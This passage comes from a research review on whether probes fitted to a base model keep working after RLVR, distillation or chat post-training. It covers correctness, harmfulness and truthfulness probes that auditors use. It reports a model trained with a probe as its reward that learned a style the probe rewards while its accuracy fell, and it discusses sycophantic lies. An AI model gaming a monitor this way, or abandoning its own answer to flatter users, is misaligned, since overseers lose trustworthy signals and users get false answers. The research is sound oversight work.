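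The difference had little practical effect. Using the refitted probe to pick one of sixteen solutions the model wrote for each puzzle raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. With the frozen probe, accuracy was 1.8 percentage points lower.

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that reinforcement learning strengthened the model's representation of correctness. The rise from 0.912 to 0.982 doesn't quite establish this, because each version of the model was probed on its own solutions. The wrong solutions may just have become easier to recognise after training. Running one fixed set of solutions through both versions would separate the two explanations. The improvement also depended on where they placed the probe. At phrases that express confidence, such as "verified" or "this works", a refitted probe's AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.852 over the same training, and at random tokens it stayed at 0.562.

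They also checked whether the trained model might internally register a correct answer while giving a wrong one. In 490 attempts, the model gave a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. A probe fitted at the start of each answer gave the correct answers an average score of 0.86 and the wrong ones 0.15, close to the 0.09 for attempts that began and ended with a wrong answer. The activations apparently followed whichever answer the model was giving at the time. This analysis used only the 0.5-billion-parameter model, because a 1.5-billion-parameter version rarely gave more than one answer. A probe refitted on the larger model also had a high AUC, 0.974.

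### How far directions move

Nabi's study of Qwen3-0.6B seems at first to contradict the SimpleRL-Zoo result. The study responds to DiRL, a training method from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) that extracts a direction separating reasoning from memorisation and adjusts the rewards to encourage exploration along it. According to Nabi, DiRL extracts the direction once and keeps it fixed, which is much like relying on a frozen probe throughout training. Nabi therefore measured whether such a direction changes during GRPO training.

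On the 400 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half factual questions, the cosine averaged 0.45 but varied widely between layers. It was high in the earliest of the 28 layers, fell to a minimum of 0.17 around layer 15, and partly recovered after that. The activations drifted more in deeper layers, from 0.01 at the first layer to 0.51 at the last, with an average of 0.24.

Nabi never applied the old probe to the trained model. The estimate that its AUC there would be about 0.90 comes from applying the cosine rule to the average cosine. The minimum cosine would imply an AUC of only about 0.69, so whether a frozen probe was still useful could depend on the layer.

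The activations moved surprisingly far for so little training. The *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, which describes the checkpoint that Nabi used, reports 60.7% accuracy on a grade-school math test at checkpoint 180, presumably meaning training step 180. The starting model scored 56.3% in the developer's own test, and its official score is 59.6%. An average drift of 0.24 corresponds to an average activation cosine of 0.76, which is lower than the 0.79 to 0.96 that Tsatsos measured after distillation on about 800,000 examples. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts, layers and token positions, but one would hardly expect a short GRPO run to move the activations further than distillation did.

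One possible explanation is that the two models in the comparison differed by more than the GRPO run. The model card names Qwen3-0.6B as the starting point, but Qwen3-0.6B is not a base model. ModuleLLM's *Qwen3-0.6B*, a documentation page for a hardware module, lists the model's training stage as both pretraining and post-training and describes separate thinking and non-thinking modes. Qwen released the pretrained-only model separately as Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Nabi refers to a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation" without specifying which weights it contains.

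If the weights came from Qwen3-0.6B, the study measured what GRPO does to a model that could already reason at length. If they came from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, it measured the combined effect of all of Qwen's post-training and the GRPO run, and a large rotation would be much less surprising. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on a base model. The rotation could also have other causes, such as a high learning rate, which the model card does not give, or a difference between the custom code and the code that ran the trained checkpoint. Repeating the measurements with both possible starting models would take little compute at this size and would help identify the cause.

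The refitted probe's perfect AUC is also weak evidence that the model preserved a concept of reasoning. Word frequencies alone separate these prompts with an AUC of 0.99, so any successor that still distinguished the two vocabularies could produce this result. The direction that moved might also have reflected topic or question format more than reasoning.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, looked at concepts closer to those that auditors care about. They started with four instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained them on mathematics or programming problems, using either SFT on reference solutions or RLVR with GRPO. They then examined seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each concept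 they took the mean activations of positive and negative examples, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, at the last input token and calculated

$$R = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert_{\text{before}}}.$$

When $R$ is below 1, training has brought the two means closer together. RLVR largely kept $R$ near 1. SFT lowered it for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while $R$ for stereotyping and coordination stayed comparatively stable.

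The models' behaviour also changed less after RLVR than after SFT, with scores on a broad set of tests moving by an average of 1.5 and 5.0 percentage points respectively. For each of the seven concepts, the change in $R$ correlated with the change in the matching behaviour, with absolute correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. The sign of the correlation varied by concept and was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, so a fall in $R$ alone does not show whether a behaviour got better or worse.

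Because $R$ measures only a length, it can't show whether a frozen probe would still work. If the difference between the class means turns from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, $R$ is 1, but a probe along the first coordinate falls to chance. Conversely, if training shrinks both the distance between the classes and the spread within each class by 13%, $R$ is 0.87, but the AUC doesn't change. The finding of Elcock and colleagues is therefore compatible with both the tiny rotations in the SimpleRL-Zoo models and the large one in Qwen3-0.6B.

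All four starting models had already learned to refuse harmful requests in earlier post-training, so these experiments also do not test transfer from a base model. They show that a short RLVR run with rewards only for mathematics and programming can leave earlier safety training mostly intact, but not what happened to the base model's own concepts.

RLVR does appear to affect the overall arrangement of activations. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a model's activations vary. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$th principal axis, the effective rank is

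$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Two axes with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. In Tülu 3.1, a family of 8-billion-parameter models built on Llama, SFT and DPO tended to raise effective rank, while RLVR tended to lower it. Rotating all the activations together leaves the shares unchanged, so effective rank, like $R$, cannot detect a pure rotation. If effective rank falls, though, training did something other than rotate the activations. The effect on a probe would depend on whether the compression happened along the probe's weights, which a measure of overall variance does not show.

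### Using the probe as the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also replaced the automatic check with the probe during training, so that the model earned a high reward whenever the probe rated its solution as probably correct. When this training started from the reinforcement-trained model, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. When it started from the SFT model, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.99 and accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

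The model had learned a style that the probe associated with correctness. Among the solutions used to fit the probe, correct ones more often contained phrases like "step by step", numbered steps and verification words. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven such features each solution contained. After training with the ordinary reward, 15% of solutions had at least three. After training from the SFT model with the probe as the reward, every solution did, and the correlation between the count and correctness had dropped from 0.32 to 0.03. One invalid solution used a 4 that was not in the puzzle, and its expression did not equal 39, the stated result.

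A good transfer result therefore depends on how the successor's developer used the probe. A probe that still works after ordinary RLVR could become useless if the developer then trained the model to score well on it, even though the scores would look better than before.

Including a probe in the reward does not always have this effect. Yeung and Ramaswamy also multiplied the probe's score by the score from the automatic check, so that a wrong solution could earn at most 0.1. The model's first answer was then correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% when the check alone set the reward, although the gain was not significant when they counted only one attempt per puzzle. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that DiRL, which adds an internal direction to GRPO's reward, improves results on mathematical and general reasoning benchmarks. Keeping an independent check on the answer in the reward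 seems to matter.

Training with the probe-only reward may also have changed how the probe's direction affects the model's accuracy. Before this training, adding the direction to the activations affected accuracy about as much as adding a random direction. After it, adding the probe's direction gave accuracy 8.3 percentage points higher than adding a random direction at one strength, but 5.2 points lower at double that strength. The test used only 97 partial solutions, so this is weak evidence of a real change.

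### Why reinforcement learning might change little

One proposed reason is that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's weights. Tsatsos cites *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Mukherjee and colleagues found that it updates only about 5% to 30% of the weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) says in its subtitle that RLVR "provably learns off the principals", meaning away from the principal directions of the weight matrices. Such changes might disturb a model's existing computations less than changes along those directions would.

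Sparse updates are consistent with the SimpleRL-Zoo result but don't guarantee it. In a model with eight billion parameters, 5% is still 400 million weights. Changing one entry in each row of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix affects only 0.02% of its entries, but it can alter every coordinate of the output, and later layers can amplify the difference. The size of the changes matters as well as their number. *Beyond Magnitude* (Huang, Meng et al., 2026) argues that even size is less informative than direction, measured by whether training made each token more or less likely. Direction also matters for probes, but in activation space, because a small shift in activations along a probe's weight vector harms the probe more than a large shift at right angles to it.

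Another reason is that the model trains on its own outputs. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model writes attempt $y$, and let $\nabla$ be the gradient with respect to its weights. Making an attempt more likely means moving the weights along $\nabla \log p(y)$. Averaged over the model's own attempts, these pushes cancel:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla \log p(y) = \nabla \sum_y p(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

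The average update in reinforcement learning therefore comes only from differences in reward between attempts. If every attempt earns the same reward, the average update is zero. SFT updates on someone else's solutions don't cancel in this way. When the next token in an example has a probability of 0.01 under the model, SFT pushes up that token's score with a strength of 0.99, compared with 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9. Text in an unfamiliar style therefore produces larger updates, including on tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right.

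The comparison by Elcock and colleagues supports this explanation, since SFT and RLVR used the same problem sets and RLVR caused much less drift. But their SFT runs also took more than twice as many steps, at two to four times the learning rate, so the source of the training text was not the only difference. The explanation also has limits, because the Olmo run trained on the model's own outputs and the frozen probe still lost 15 percentage points of accuracy. Each update draws on text from the latest version of the model, so small movements can add up over a long run.

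Many runs also include a penalty for drifting from a reference model's output probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Elcock and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to SFT in two models. With a coefficient of 0.05, average behavioural drift fell only from 4.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and with a coefficient of 0.5 it fell to 2.3. Their RLVR runs used a coefficient of only 0.005, yet drift averaged 1.5 points across all four models. The coefficients are not strictly comparable, because they are balanced against different training objectives, but these results make it unlikely that the penalty was the main reason for RLVR's small drift.

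A stronger penalty had some effect on the activations. For one model trained on mathematics, the distance ratio $R$ for refusal rose from 0.87 to 0.92 as the penalty coefficient increased. Still, a penalty on outputs is not guaranteed to protect a probe. Lee and Kondor proved that two models with identical outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by an invertible linear map. A probe trained on the first model would generally fail on the second.

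Run length is a simpler explanation. Elcock and colleagues trained for 150 to 200 steps and Yeung and Ramaswamy for 100, while the Olmo probe lost its 15 points over 2,400 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Length can't explain everything, since Nabi's large rotation apparently followed a short run, if the starting model was the one on the model card. The Olmo study also used a different concept and a more fragile type of probe than the SimpleRL-Zoo test. Running Tsatsos's harmful-request probe on the same Olmo checkpoints would show how much of the loss came from training length. Until then, the Olmo probe's steady decline is a good reason to retest a frozen probe at intervals during long reinforcement learning.

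## Harmfulness probes on distilled reasoning models

Distillation changes a model's activations far more than the SimpleRL-Zoo runs did, so it is a harder test for a frozen probe. In October 2026, Tsatsos tested frozen probes for harmful requests on four distilled reasoning models. The probes ranked prompts about as well as they did on the base models, even though the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by more than 30°. It is less clear how much the rankings reflect harm rather than alarming language.

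### Four base models and eight successors

The base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The experiment used two models trained from each base model, DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model and the original developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The chat models are a useful comparison because they have the same base models but were not trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

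DeepSeek trained its distilled models heavily. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a batch size of 64, so two to three passes over 800,000 examples come to roughly 25,000 to 37,500 updates, compared with 2,400 in the Olmo coding run. The initial learning rates for these four models were also about 20 times the rate DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Update counts and learning rates don't directly determine how far the activations move, but these differences make it less surprising that distillation moved them much further.

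Tsatsos trained the probes on the 450 prompts in XSTest, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. Tsatsos merged the 18 prompt types into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Each probe was trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, with each group held out once.

A second set of 2,474 prompts was not used in training. It included 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse too much. Of these, 1,319 sound harmful but are benign, and 655 are toxic. The other 500 were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, such as a request for tips on staying healthy.

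### Accuracy on the successors

On XSTest, the AUC of the frozen probes changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models. The table gives averages over the eight held-out groups.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Change on distilled model | Rotation in distilled model | Change on chat model | Rotation in chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
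| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

The 95% intervals for all four distilled models include zero, but they don't rule out a loss. The interval for Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends to a loss of 0.045. All the intervals are also too narrow, because any two of the eight probes shared six of their seven training groups, so their errors are correlated. Tsatsos rightly puts more weight on the agreement between families and between the two prompt sets than on any single interval.

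A probe can also get worse on one subject while its average changes little. In the main analysis, the layer could differ between held-out groups. When Tsatsos fixed a single layer for each family, the Llama probe's AUC fell by 0.019 on the distilled model. Two groups account for the whole drop, with losses of 0.125 on historical events and 0.062 on privacy, while the other six improved slightly on average. The two groups that got worse have only 50 and 75 prompts, so their losses could be due to chance. Still, an auditor who cares about one kind of request should test it separately.

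For OR-Bench, Tsatsos trained each probe once on all of XSTest and applied it at a fixed layer. The frozen probes' AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.042 on the distilled models and rose on all four chat models.

| Base model | Old probe on base model | Old probe on distilled model | Refitted probe on distilled model | Old probe on chat model | Refitted probe on chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.746 | 0.763 | 0.735 |
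| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.713 | 0.693 | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.815 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.851 | 0.871 |

Two of the changes on distilled models are statistically distinguishable from zero: a gain of 0.042 for Llama and a loss of 0.015 for Qwen2.5-32B. Llama was also the family with the weakest probe to begin with.

Fitting a new probe on the distilled models would have raised the AUC by only 0.002 to 0.022, so an auditor lost very little by keeping the old one. On the Llama and Qwen2.5-14B chat models, a new probe would have raised it by about 0.06. Developers often train chat models to recognize which requests to refuse, and this may give a new probe an additional signal to detect. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, note that DeepSeek documents no such training for its distilled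 models. This explanation is speculative, however, and refitting made the probe worse on the Qwen2.5-Math-7B chat model.

### What the rotation did and did not cost

Tsatsos found that distillation rotated the direction at every layer of every network, even though AUC changed little. The size of the rotation was a poor guide to the change in accuracy. The largest change on XSTest, a gain of 0.027, came with a rotation of 17.4°, while the largest rotation, 35.1°, came with a loss of 0.011.

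The 38 control directions rotated by similar amounts under distillation. In three families, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 directions based on arbitrary splits of the prompt groups, while in Qwen2.5-Math-7B it rotated slightly less than all of them. The margins were about 0.01 in cosine, or roughly one degree at these angles. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every family.

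The 35 splits have limited variety. Each is a difference between averages of the same eight groups, so they all lie in a space of at most seven dimensions. They also all contrast subjects, such as homonyms and historical events with privacy and discrimination. They are good evidence that distillation did not single out the safety direction, but they don't show how a direction for something like honesty would have moved.

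The frozen probes kept 98% of the distilled model's class separation, measured in $d'$, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 88% for Llama, 92% for Qwen2.5-14B and 95% for Qwen2.5-32B. If rotation were the only change, the cosine rule would predict 82% to 86%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights.

This is plausible, but the differences look smaller when converted back to AUC. On the distilled Llama, a refitted probe reached 0.930, from which the cosine rule predicts 0.886 for the frozen probe, and the frozen probe reached 0.897. It beat the prediction by 0.014 on Qwen2.5-14B and by 0.010 on Qwen2.5-32B. The gap was large only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the frozen probe reached 0.875 against a predicted 0.833.

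The statistical evidence for the pattern is also weak. Tsatsos reports a p-value of 0.035, which treats the four families as independent observations. They are hardly independent, since three of the four base models belong to the Qwen2.5 series and all four tests used the same prompts. Within families, only the interval for Qwen2.5-Math-7B excludes zero. The result also depends on the averaging method. Tsatsos calculated the share for each held-out group and then averaged the shares. Averaging the AUCs first gives shares of 97%, 86%, 91% and 91%, and a p-value of about 0.07. For the chat models, the difference from the cosine was positive in two families and negative in the other two. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory, which seems right.

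A simpler reason the AUC held up is that distillation made the two classes slightly easier to separate, so the original probe could miss part of the separation and still score about as well as before. In all four families, a probe refitted to the distilled model scored 0.003 to 0.026 higher than the original probe had on the base model.

### Harm or alarming words

A probe that mostly detects vocabulary would probably transfer anyway, so the result is more informative about harmfulness if the probe can do something a word-based classifier can't.

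Tsatsos trained text-only classifiers on the same XSTest groups. Like the probes, they were logistic regressions, but they used counts of words or character sequences, with rare ones weighted more heavily. Single words gave an AUC of 0.679, prompt length gave 0.508, and sequences of three to five characters gave the best result, 0.728. The probes on the base models beat that best result by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, and did so in all eight groups for all four families. On these prompts at least, the activations carry information about harm that word and character counts do not.

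The probes' advantage over text classification was smaller on OR-Bench, where the same kind of text classifier scored 0.640. The probes beat it by 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B, 0.11 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.06 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.03 for Llama. The Llama probe's interval overlaps the classifier's.

A logistic regression has a natural threshold at a score of zero, where it estimates the probability of harm at one half. At that threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions, and 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful. The AUC for separating toxic prompts from Alpaca instructions is high, at 0.944 to 0.998, but that comparison leaves out the harmful-sounding benign prompts. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those benign prompts, so their decisions changed even though the AUC was stable.

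Tsatsos also tried to translate the safety direction into words by passing it through the part of the model that turns activations into next-token scores. In Qwen2.5-14B, the tokens most associated with "unsafe" included "anonymous" and "contraception" before distillation, and "anonymous" and "privacy" after it. These look more like the subjects of XSTest prompts than like harm in general. In two of the model families, however, the method returned only word fragments, and Tsatsos does not base any conclusions on it.

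Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had already made a much stronger case against this kind of probe. They fitted linear probes to the last token's activation in chat models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. When they trained the probes on benign prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from one of two datasets, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in datasets not used for training.

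Wang and colleagues don't report AUCs, but their results on benign prompts suggest that such a low detection rate often reflects a failure to rank harmful prompts above benign ones, not just a badly placed threshold. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, one probe wrongly flagged about 10% of a new set of benign prompts but none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection. If the probe had ranked prompts well and its threshold were simply too high, it would have missed harmful prompts but rarely flagged benign ones.

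To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, so most of the signal evidently came from phrasing. A naive Bayes classifier, which counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets, with accuracy mostly above 95%.

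Wang and colleagues tried other kinds of classifier on one model, found the same failure, and concluded that reliance on surface patterns is inherent to probing. That conclusion is too strong, because phrasing alone was almost enough to identify the harmful prompts in their training data. A probe could fit that data about as well with a direction for style as with one for harm. XSTest puts the same alarming words in both harmful and benign prompts, and a linear probe trained on it beats a text-only baseline. Wang and colleagues also found that the models sorted harmful prompts from benign ones with at least 96.5% accuracy when asked directly, so the information is in the models. Much of the probes' failure seems to come from the examples used to train them.

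However, better training examples only partly solve the problem. The probes of Wang and colleagues wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest's balanced wording, and they still wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's prompts, which sound alarming but are benign. The two rates come from different prompts and models, so the gap between them does not measure how much XSTest helped.

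Ordinary post-training does not seem to fix the problem either. Wang and colleagues fitted separate probes to three base models and their chat versions, then tested them on unfamiliar harmful prompts. Detection went from 33.1% in the base model to 34.2% in the chat version for Gemma-3-4B, from 46.7% to 41.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 45.7% to 43.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Wang and colleagues describe the chat models as marginally better, but by these figures only Gemma improved. They did not test reasoning models.

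For an auditor, successful transfer does not show that a probe is good. Tsatsos showed that the probes were about as good after transfer as before, but some were not very good on OR-Bench to begin with.

### Base-model probes on chat models

Before Tsatsos's experiment, the closest evidence on transfer came from chat models. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) fitted probes to the base models Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B, then applied the probes to the chat versions. None of these models had been trained to reason at length.

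Shrivastava and Holtzman trained each probe to predict a number that chat models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in a certain occupation, rather than to detect harmful requests. The probe's input was the activation at the end of a neutral sentence made up of "This document describes" and the name of an occupation, country or person. They used the base model's own answers as training labels, since base models rarely refuse. They then compared the frozen probe's predictions with the answers the chat model gave when they prompted it in ways that got around its refusals. The test did not depend on whether any of the answers were true.

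Shrivastava and Holtzman say that probes "sometimes" transfer. For many questions about countries and occupations, the frozen probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe fitted to the chat model. Transfer was clearly worse for political leaders and invented people. Probes fitted to the chat model were often poor in these cases too, so there may have been no stable linear representation to transfer.

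A failure in this test is harder to interpret than one in Tsatsos's, where the label of each prompt stayed fixed while the model changed. In this test, instruction tuning could change both the activations and the answers. If the base model put the average IQ of librarians at 115 and the chat model put it at 105, a probe that had transferred perfectly would still look wrong. The successes may also be slightly inflated, because Shrivastava and Holtzman scored probes at whichever layer did best on the evaluation data.

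Another result is some evidence that chat models use this information. When Shrivastava and Holtzman had Gemma-2-9B's chat version choose repeatedly between pairs of occupations, the resulting rankings for IQ and for the share of women correlated above 0.7 with the predictions of probes fitted to that model. This is only a correlation, and it did not involve the base model's probes.

### Chat format, reasoning text and behaviour

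All four of Tsatsos's distilled models learned from the same teacher and the same 800,000 examples. The result may not hold for models that learned from a different teacher, or for models trained with both SFT and RLVR, as Olmo 3 Think was. Tsatsos also loaded the 32-billion-parameter models with their weights compressed to four bits each, and the experiment does not show whether this affected the comparison.

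The prompts were raw text, so the results don't show how well these probes would transfer in the chat format that a deployed reasoning model normally receives.

The probes also used only the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. This may be enough for judging the request, but it is less useful for predicting the response. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied two of the same distilled models and found that whether a model refuses can depend on the reasoning it happens to write, in some cases on the first sentence. A probe on the prompt gives the same score whatever reasoning follows.

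A probe's prediction also depends on where in the reasoning it is applied. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained probes to predict refusal and applied them throughout the reasoning of several models, including R1 distillations. In the models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. A single reading taken halfway through would therefore have wrongly predicted a refusal.

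Tsatsos's labels record what a well-behaved model should refuse, not what these models did. The experiment also did not alter the activations to test whether the safety direction affects the output, which good classification doesn't guarantee. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, by Liu and Sreedhar, studied directions for cognitive biases, such as neglecting base rates. Adding such a direction to the activations controlled an instruction-tuned model, but the effect did not carry over cleanly to a reasoning-distilled sibling.

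## Truthfulness probes before and after post-training

Most evidence on whether truthfulness probes still work after post-training comes from instruction-tuned and chat models, which have not been trained to reason at length. On those models, a base-model probe for simple facts works almost as well as it does on the base model. Probes are much worse at detecting falsehoods that are sycophantic or that conceal the model's knowledge, and post-training may have increased this difference.

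### Simple facts

Du and colleagues fitted probes to the base model Llama-3.1-8B and applied them unchanged to two models trained from it. One was Meta's instruction-tuned version, and the other had gone through only SFT, on the Tulu 3 data. The six sets of statements covered cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and general science ("Cacti store water in their ears"). Du and colleagues computed each probe as the difference of means at layer 12 on five of the sets and tested it on the sixth, so both the topic and the model were new to the probe. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

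| Test statements | Old probe on base model | Refitted probe on instruct model | Old probe on instruct model | Old minus refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 | +1.26 |
| Spanish words | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 | +3.76 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 | +3.45 |
| Animals | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 | −2.29 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 | −1.05 |
| General science | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 | −1.61 |

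On average, the old probe was 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the instruct model's own probe. The difference ranged from −0.4 to +2.2 points on the SFT model and from −0.2 to +4.7 on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Du and colleagues also tried an SFT version of Mistral but dropped it because it did no better than guessing on these statements.

The old probe's small advantage is probably unimportant. Both probes had to generalise from five topics to a sixth, and the base model's direction happened to do so slightly better. Some test sets were also small, and the 2.3 points lost on animals are about four of the 164 statements.

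These accuracies depend on the probe's threshold as well as its ranking. Du and colleagues' formula for the probe has no offset. If they applied it without recentring each model's activations, their result also means that post-training barely shifted the scores relative to zero. Recentring would have hidden even a large shift.

The old direction also worked for steering. Du and colleagues showed the models four worked examples and asked whether a further statement was TRUE or FALSE, while adding the truth direction to the activations at layers 8 to 12. Let $P$ be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE over a set of false statements. The effect of steering them towards TRUE is

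$$\frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}},$$

which is 1 if the model becomes certain that every false statement is true. If steering raises $P$ from −0.8 to 0.8, for example, the effect is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89.

On the Llama instruct model, the base direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the model's own direction. The two directions' effects differed by at most 0.04 on any set. With either direction, the model answered TRUE to "The city of Paris is in China" with a probability of 0.94.

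Du and colleagues also copied individual activations from one model's run on a true statement into another model's run on a false one, to see whether the answer would flip. Copying from the base model into the post-trained models almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training kept the base model's representations of facts and added new ones. If so, a probe fitted to a post-trained model could fail on the base model, even though a probe fitted to the base model works on both.

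The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with the one found after post-training. When Du and colleagues removed the base direction from the Llama instruct model, the model still refused 95% of harmful prompts, compared with 1% when they removed its own direction. Part of this difference could come from the prompts, because the two models had different chat templates and the directions came from different token positions. The result doesn't contradict Tsatsos's, because Tsatsos used probes to classify requests, not to control responses.

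### Sycophantic lies

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a wider range of truths and lies. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the others. But the same probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user.

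To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model a science question with no context and recorded its answer. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert who favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same expert favoured the model's original answer.

A probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on each, including the sycophantic lies. The activations therefore contain a direction that works for both simple facts and sycophancy, but fitting a probe to facts alone does not find it.

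Ying and colleagues then compared the base and chat versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In both base models, a probe fitted to the other kinds of truth, excluding ethics, detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74. In the chat models, the AUC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller, and the separation ($d'$) fell from 0.91 to 0.43 and 0.32, respectively. They interpret this as post-training pushing sycophantic lies away from other falsehoods, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

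Ying and colleagues fitted a new probe to each model, so the fall shows that facts and sycophancy became less alike within the model, not that an old probe stopped working. The result also depends on the fitting method. In two Qwen2.5 models, the fall appeared only after the researchers increased the penalty on the probe's weights from 0.0001 to 1.

The labels may also be wrong. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that a prompt can change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier one may not be a lie. A chat model might find a physics professor's opinion more persuasive than a base model does. If the chat model came to represent the professor's answer as true, a truth probe would be right not to flag the model for repeating it.

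### Predicting transfer with a weighted cosine

Ying and colleagues could explain almost all of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, using a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations. For two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores. The whole expression is therefore just the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same examples.

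The weighted cosine can differ greatly from the plain cosine. Suppose $w_A = (1, 10)$ and $w_B = (1, -10)$, and the activations' two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The plain cosine is $(1 - 100)/101$, or −0.98, so the probes appear nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is $(1 - 0.01)/(1 + 0.01)$, or +0.98, because the activations hardly vary along the second coordinate and the large weights there have little effect.

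In the 70-billion-parameter model, the activations have 8,192 coordinates but effectively vary in fewer than 200 directions, so many of a probe's weights may have little influence on its scores. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine between the two datasets' probes had an $R^2$ of 0.98 with the transfer AUC, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. The plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, including definitions and empirical facts, even though a probe transferred between those two with an AUC of 0.99.

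The close fit is less surprising if we read the formula as a correlation, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe will usually rank the examples well too. The measure is of limited use for predicting AUC, since it requires a probe fitted to the test dataset, and anyone with the labels to fit one could measure the AUC directly. It is more useful for interpreting a low plain cosine. The same calculation could compare a frozen probe with a refitted one on a later model's activations, although Ying and colleagues used it only between datasets within one model.

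### How the two results fit together

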